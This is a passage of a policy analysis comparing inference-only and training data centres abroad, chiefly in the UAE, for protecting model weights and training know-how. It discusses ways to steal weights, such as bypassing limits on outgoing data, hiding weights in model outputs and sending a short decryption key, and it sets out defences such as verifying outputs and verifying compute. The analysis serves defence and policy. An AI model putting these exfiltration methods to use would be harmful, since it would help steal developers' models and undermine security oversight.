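China was poorly placed in 2025 to replace the United States as the Gulf's supplier of AI chips, though supporters also warned that it would if the United States didn't sell them. Just Security reported that the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. The American deal reportedly allowed the UAE to buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, more than the roughly 400,000 AI chips that Huawei's manufacturer was expected to produce in 2025.

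Critics answer that dependence can be mutual. An unnamed administration official said the deal might put the world's most powerful AI training facility in the UAE by 2029. The more American companies rely on such a campus, the more they would lose in a dispute with its host. G42 was to receive about a fifth of the chips and American companies the rest, but it was unclear whether G42 might own the whole cluster and rent most of it out. If it did, an American developer would be running its model on hardware owned by a company under Emirati control.

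The critics' other main objection is that the US loses oversight. Just Security argues that the July rule leaves the US government with less information about Gulf sites and less legal authority over them, which may make it harder to protect weights from theft. It found no new security commitments from the UAE in return and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It also notes that President Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm, and suggests that these ties may have helped the UAE's case.

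One of these complaints is now weaker. In July, Just Security warned that the UAE rule had removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The November rule put limits back on that use, though it did nothing comparable for model weights. Its control on large-scale service to Chinese companies applies worldwide, and the UAE approvals don't override it.

The war has also weakened the commercial case for building data centres in the Gulf. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security modelled the effects of a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment, and under these conditions a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

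The critics have the stronger case on the narrower question of protecting weights. Dependence on American technology gives a host a reason not to steal a model, but it doesn't make theft harder or help anyone detect it. Licence conditions could do both if they required particular defences and regular inspections. Vendors can put similar conditions in their contracts, but a vendor can threaten to withhold only its own next model, while the US government can withhold the chips that every model needs. The government will have a chance to restore some of its conditions by April 2027, the deadline for G42 and Core42 to become American companies or apply again.

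## Whether inference-only sites are safer than training sites

A vendor or government that sets conditions for a site abroad can specify what kind of work the site does. The usual proposal is to train models at home and use foreign sites only to run them. Those sites would then have the finished weights but few of the secrets of how the models were trained.

### What each site holds

| Asset | Inference-only site | Training site |
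|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | In memory for as long as the service runs, often in several copies | Present at the end of a run, until the owner removes them |
| Checkpoints and training state | None | Many, including models the developer hasn't released |
| Training code | None, only the software that runs the model | The full code, which changes constantly |
| Training data | None | Much or all of it |
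| Experimental results | None, only figures on how the service performs | Records of what worked and what failed |
| Staff with deep access | Few or none | Researchers and engineers who run their own code near the weights |
| Network links | Requests in and answers out | Very fast links between chips, plus links to the developer's offices |
| Computing power | Anything from one server to a large data centre | Usually a large cluster |

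The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats training data centres as a separate class of infrastructure because they concentrate weights, algorithms and training data in one place. Training sites may also hold checkpoints that are more dangerous than the finished model, since one saved before safety training can have the model's abilities without its refusals.

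A training site may also hold better models than any customer can use. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get a growing share of a model's value from using it for their own research rather than from selling access. A developer in that position might never send its best model to an inference site.

Who works at a site affects the risk to know-how more than the risk to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a casual chat. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could easily get such ideas from people. A host with many AI researchers in its capital has many chances to befriend or recruit one, whereas a technician who replaces memory modules in a Gemini server has almost no know-how to reveal.

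### How big the files are

A model with one trillion weights takes up about 1 terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, if each weight occupies one byte. Training it takes far more space. One common method, mixed-precision training with an algorithm called Adam, keeps several numbers for every weight:

- the weight itself, in 2 bytes
- its gradient, the latest correction, in 2 bytes
- a more precise copy of the weight, in 4 bytes
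- two running averages based on past gradients, in 8 bytes

That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB in all. A thief who only wants to run the model needs little besides the weights, so the size of this training state doesn't protect the model. The table shows how long it takes to copy each file at three speeds. The slowest is an example limit that RAND gave in 2024 for a server holding secret weights.

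| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to four bits | 0.5 TB | 40 seconds | 4.6 days | About 143 years |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 80 seconds | 9.3 days | About 285 years |
| Full training state | 16 TB | 21 minutes | 148 days | About 4,600 years |
| A 256-bit decryption key | 32 bytes | Instant | Instant | Under a third of a second |

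Real transfers are slower than a cable's top speed. *RollArt* (2025) reports that copying a 61-gigabyte model from a training cluster to an inference cluster took about 30 seconds over an ordinary network connection. At that rate, copying 1 terabyte would take about eight minutes, which is still too little time for most security teams to react.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is meant to make theft too slow to be worthwhile. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. RAND suggested that on machines where researchers can run any code they like, total output per year should stay below 1% of the size of the weights. The experts it interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't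 work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

The limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let the site's normal output through. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 tokens a second, and about four bytes of text per token, one on-site server sends out roughly 3.5 gigabytes of answers a day. If the owner set the limit at that level, stealing 1 TB would take about 290 days, even if the thief replaced every answer with stolen data. A data centre with 1,000 such servers would need a limit 1,000 times higher, which would allow the same theft in about seven hours.

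An attacker who controls a server can also hide the model's weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check against this. A language model picks its words partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. A second machine that knows the seed can redo the calculation and see whether the model would have given that answer. The check has to allow for small differences between computers, so an attacker can still hide some data, but only a limited amount. From tests on open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking would increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days.

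*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests stricter limits for stronger models. The strongest would send only a few bits at a time, by answering a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model would write the full text for the user.

Training sites can also limit outbound data. A training site has no outside customers, so it may have little to send out from day to day, but the finished weights must eventually leave if the developer wants to serve them elsewhere. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts a hardware cap on data leaving the rooms that hold the weights and requires encrypted physical media for anything larger. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

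These defences assume that the owner controls how data can leave the site. At a site abroad, the device that enforces the limit is in the host's building, so the host can connect a cable that bypasses it. The guards also work for the host, so it can carry drives out of the building.

A host that has already copied the encrypted weights needs only the key, which is 32 bytes long and would take a fraction of a second to send even under RAND's limit on outgoing data. At a foreign site, such limits are therefore useful mainly against attackers other than the host, such as Chinese hackers who break in over the network.

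### What the owner gains by only running models

Running a finished model takes a fairly small set of programs that rarely change. The owner can audit them, record their measurements and refuse the key to anything else. Researchers at a training site write new code every day, so the owner would have to keep adding to the approved list or make it so loose that a thief's code could pass.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes taking full advantage of this with sites that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says developers could build such a site today to SL5, the level it thought nobody could reach in 2024. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response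 and pilot projects, because the fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would be too inconvenient for most other users.

Comer and Young (2026) describe a similar design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, with no networking, very few people on site and a tolerance for delays in service. They also found that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". This counts against placing a frontier model on a standard Dell server, however good the software is.

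The security of RAND's design still depends on who controls physical access. If a ministry guarded the site, the fixed software would protect the model from careless users and remote hackers, but not from the ministry.

The owner's most reliable protection against the host is choosing which model to put on the site. A site that trains frontier models has to hold the newest weights, but an inference-only site can run an older or smaller model, as Google's connected server does. This limits the loss even if every other defence fails.

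### More copies, more chances

Inference sites tend to multiply because each country wants its own. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. With 50 sites, the chance that at least one loses its weights in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A single training site would have to be about forty times as risky as each inference site to match that.

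The 1% is only an illustration, and the sites wouldn't really be independent. If they all used the same hardware and software, one flaw could expose all of them. But the calculation shows why a vendor can't judge a new site only by that site's security. A developer that trains abroad also has to serve the finished model from somewhere, so a training site abroad adds to these risks.

### Training that looks like inference

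Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say which sites train models. During this training, a model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is inference. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSE* that rollouts took more than 70% of the time needed to train AI agents this way.

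The chips that produce rollouts don't have to be the ones that update the weights. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a run on 512 Nvidia H200s, half for rollouts and half for training. *AuroraRL* (2026) keeps one central training cluster and spreads the rollouts across regions and cloud companies, and *ECHO-2* (2026) also moves them out of the main data centre to save money. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the rollouts run on standard inference servers.

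Gao and colleagues ran rollouts on GPUs that were also serving customers. Such GPUs are often idle, and the ones they measured used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. Borrowing the spare capacity made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on systems with a fixed number of GPUs, without slowing the customers' service beyond its targets. The rollout GPUs need a new version of the model after each training step, but more than 95% of the weights stay the same, so the update took less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit connection. These tests used models with 8 and 32 billion weights, so updating a frontier model would take longer.

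A vendor could use the same method to turn a site that officially only runs models into part of its training system, perhaps at night when local customers are asleep. The site would then receive a stream of unreleased checkpoints, along with the practice tasks, which are also training secrets. A contract that bans only "training" might allow this. A better contract would require the site to run one fixed, finished version of a model until both sides approve another.

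### Can anyone enforce "inference-only"?

The host could also break the rule by using the chips to train its own models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that AI chips can train or run a wide range of models, and that American companies can't control how the chips are used after selling them.

How much this matters depends on the number of chips. The *Qwen-CUA* run took about 61,440 GPU-hours, which would take the eight H200s in a connected Gemini server 320 days. The model's training state also wouldn't fit in the server's GPU memory. At 16 bytes for each of the model's 397 billion weights, it comes to 6.4 TB, while the eight GPUs have about 1.1 TB in total. The host could still use the server to fine-tune a smaller open-weight model.

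By contrast, a large campus with 200 megawatts of power could run about 100,000 chips, nearly 200 times as many as the *Qwen-CUA* run used. This assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, the estimate for the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Medium-sized sites might also be linked for training. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) discusses connecting European data centres to train frontier models across several sites.

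#### Methods for telling the two apart

Researchers have proposed several ways to check what a data centre is doing, mostly to help countries verify AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites work by Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power, and colleagues on classifying workloads from the outside. Measurements such as power use may show whether a data centre is developing a model or serving one. Training rollouts are hard to identify this way because a chip producing them does much the same work as a chip answering customers.

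*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours slow connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions only send text. A verifier could therefore allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only a very slow link out of each group. Each group could then serve a model but couldn't easily join a larger training run.

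A slow link would also hinder rollouts if it limited incoming data. If 5% of a trillion one-byte weights changed, the update would be at least 50 gigabytes and take about 11 hours to send at 10 megabits a second, whereas the *Qwen-CUA* run updated its model about every seven minutes.

Another method is to account for all of a site's computing time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would issue a receipt for every job. If the receipts added up to the data centre's full capacity and none of them was for training, there would be no time left for a secret training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes signed certificates. Both depend on features that chip makers would have to build in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a verifier could rerun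 some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. A ministry would probably refuse this, since the jobs contain its officials' questions.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world to avoid relying on the chips. It does not address whether the declared work is allowed. The recordings would also reveal little about an air-gapped site, where a training run could begin and end without sending anything out.

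The vendor may already have a rough way to check whether a connected server is being used for training. If Gemini's confidential virtual machine holds all eight GPUs, the host can't train on them while Gemini is running, and Google would notice if Gemini stopped for days. At an air-gapped site, the vendor couldn't detect such an outage remotely, so it would have to send inspectors.

*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) also recommends unannounced inspections for Gulf sites, because someone with physical access to a GPU can fake the location it reports. It quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that someone could simply visit a data centre and count the server racks. Counting racks would show whether the chips were still there, but not what they had been computing.

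### Where analysts would train and where they would serve

The analysts who have compared the two worry more about developing models abroad than about serving them there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says the risks are greatest at sites that develop frontier models, and it counts inference for research as development. Separating development from serving is more useful than separating training from inference, because it groups rollouts with the riskier work.

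Brookings also notes that inference works better close to users, because distance delays the answers, while developers can train a model almost anywhere. It doesn't say which countries should get which work, but it plans to publish a framework for deciding this by about May 2027. Funding for the framework comes from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which sells on-site models.

Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer, an AI news publication, that weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" if American companies built abroad. Pilz, another researcher it interviewed, said China would find it much easier to steal models that companies trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

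Patel and colleagues are more optimistic. They support the Gulf deals and think the weights can be safe there if they are protected as well as they would be in the United States, including with rate limits, background checks and secure hardware. But they expect American companies to operate most of the computing power, so their argument doesn't cover a server that a ministry runs for itself.

Thiergart and colleagues hold training and inference to the same rules. RAND's support for inference-only sites is consistent with this, since RAND would still hold those sites to SL5.

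#### What Stargate UAE is for

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026 and said the site could provide computing power within a radius of 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Distance to users matters mainly for inference, so the focus on nearby population suggests that the site is meant for serving models.

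Patel and colleagues expect the 5-gigawatt campus around Stargate UAE to meet demand for both training and inference. According to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, the UAE and Saudi Arabia want to host the data centres that developers need to train powerful models. A promise to keep Stargate UAE inference-only would therefore conflict with the host's ambitions, and the hardware wouldn't enforce it.

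American developers don't yet have to train abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It considers this lead fragile because limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition are making it harder to build more clusters there.

### The answer depends on the loss

An inference-only site is somewhat safer from outside hackers trying to steal the weights than a training site holding the same model, because it has less software and fewer people to attack. The difference is small when the host is the attacker, because the host can exploit the same hardware weaknesses at either site, and the inference site keeps the weights in memory for longer. Training sites usually hold newer models, so a developer that trains at home and sends only older models abroad would lose less if the weights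 were stolen. Most of that benefit comes from the age of the models and would disappear if the developer started sending its newest one.

Know-how is clearly safer at inference-only sites than at training sites. A thief would not get the training code, the data, the results of failed experiments or access to the researchers who remember them. This is true only while the site runs finished models and the developer doesn't use it for training rollouts.

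An inference-only site may carry a greater risk of misuse than a training site, because its purpose is to let people in the host country use the model. They can ask it for prohibited help or save its answers to distill into another model. A training site run entirely by an American developer needn't give the host any access to a model. The host would have to take over the site before it could misuse anything, although it could then train models without safeguards. Pilz also warned that Gulf states could train models for China on chips they already have.

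The value of the computing power a host could seize depends more on the number of chips and the links between them than on whether the site was used for training or inference. A host gains little by seizing one Gemini server, but it could use a large inference campus for training if the chips have fast connections, as they typically do in Stargate projects. Builders could make an inference campus less useful for training by connecting the chips only in small groups, but they would have to decide that before construction.

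A host can also benefit from a large site without seizing it. Brookings warns that training clusters are slow and costly to replace, so a country that housed many of them could use them as leverage in a dispute with the United States. Inference sites give a host less leverage, because the vendor can serve most of its customers from another country, though with slower answers. The main exceptions are customers who can't send their data abroad, many of whom are in the host's own government.
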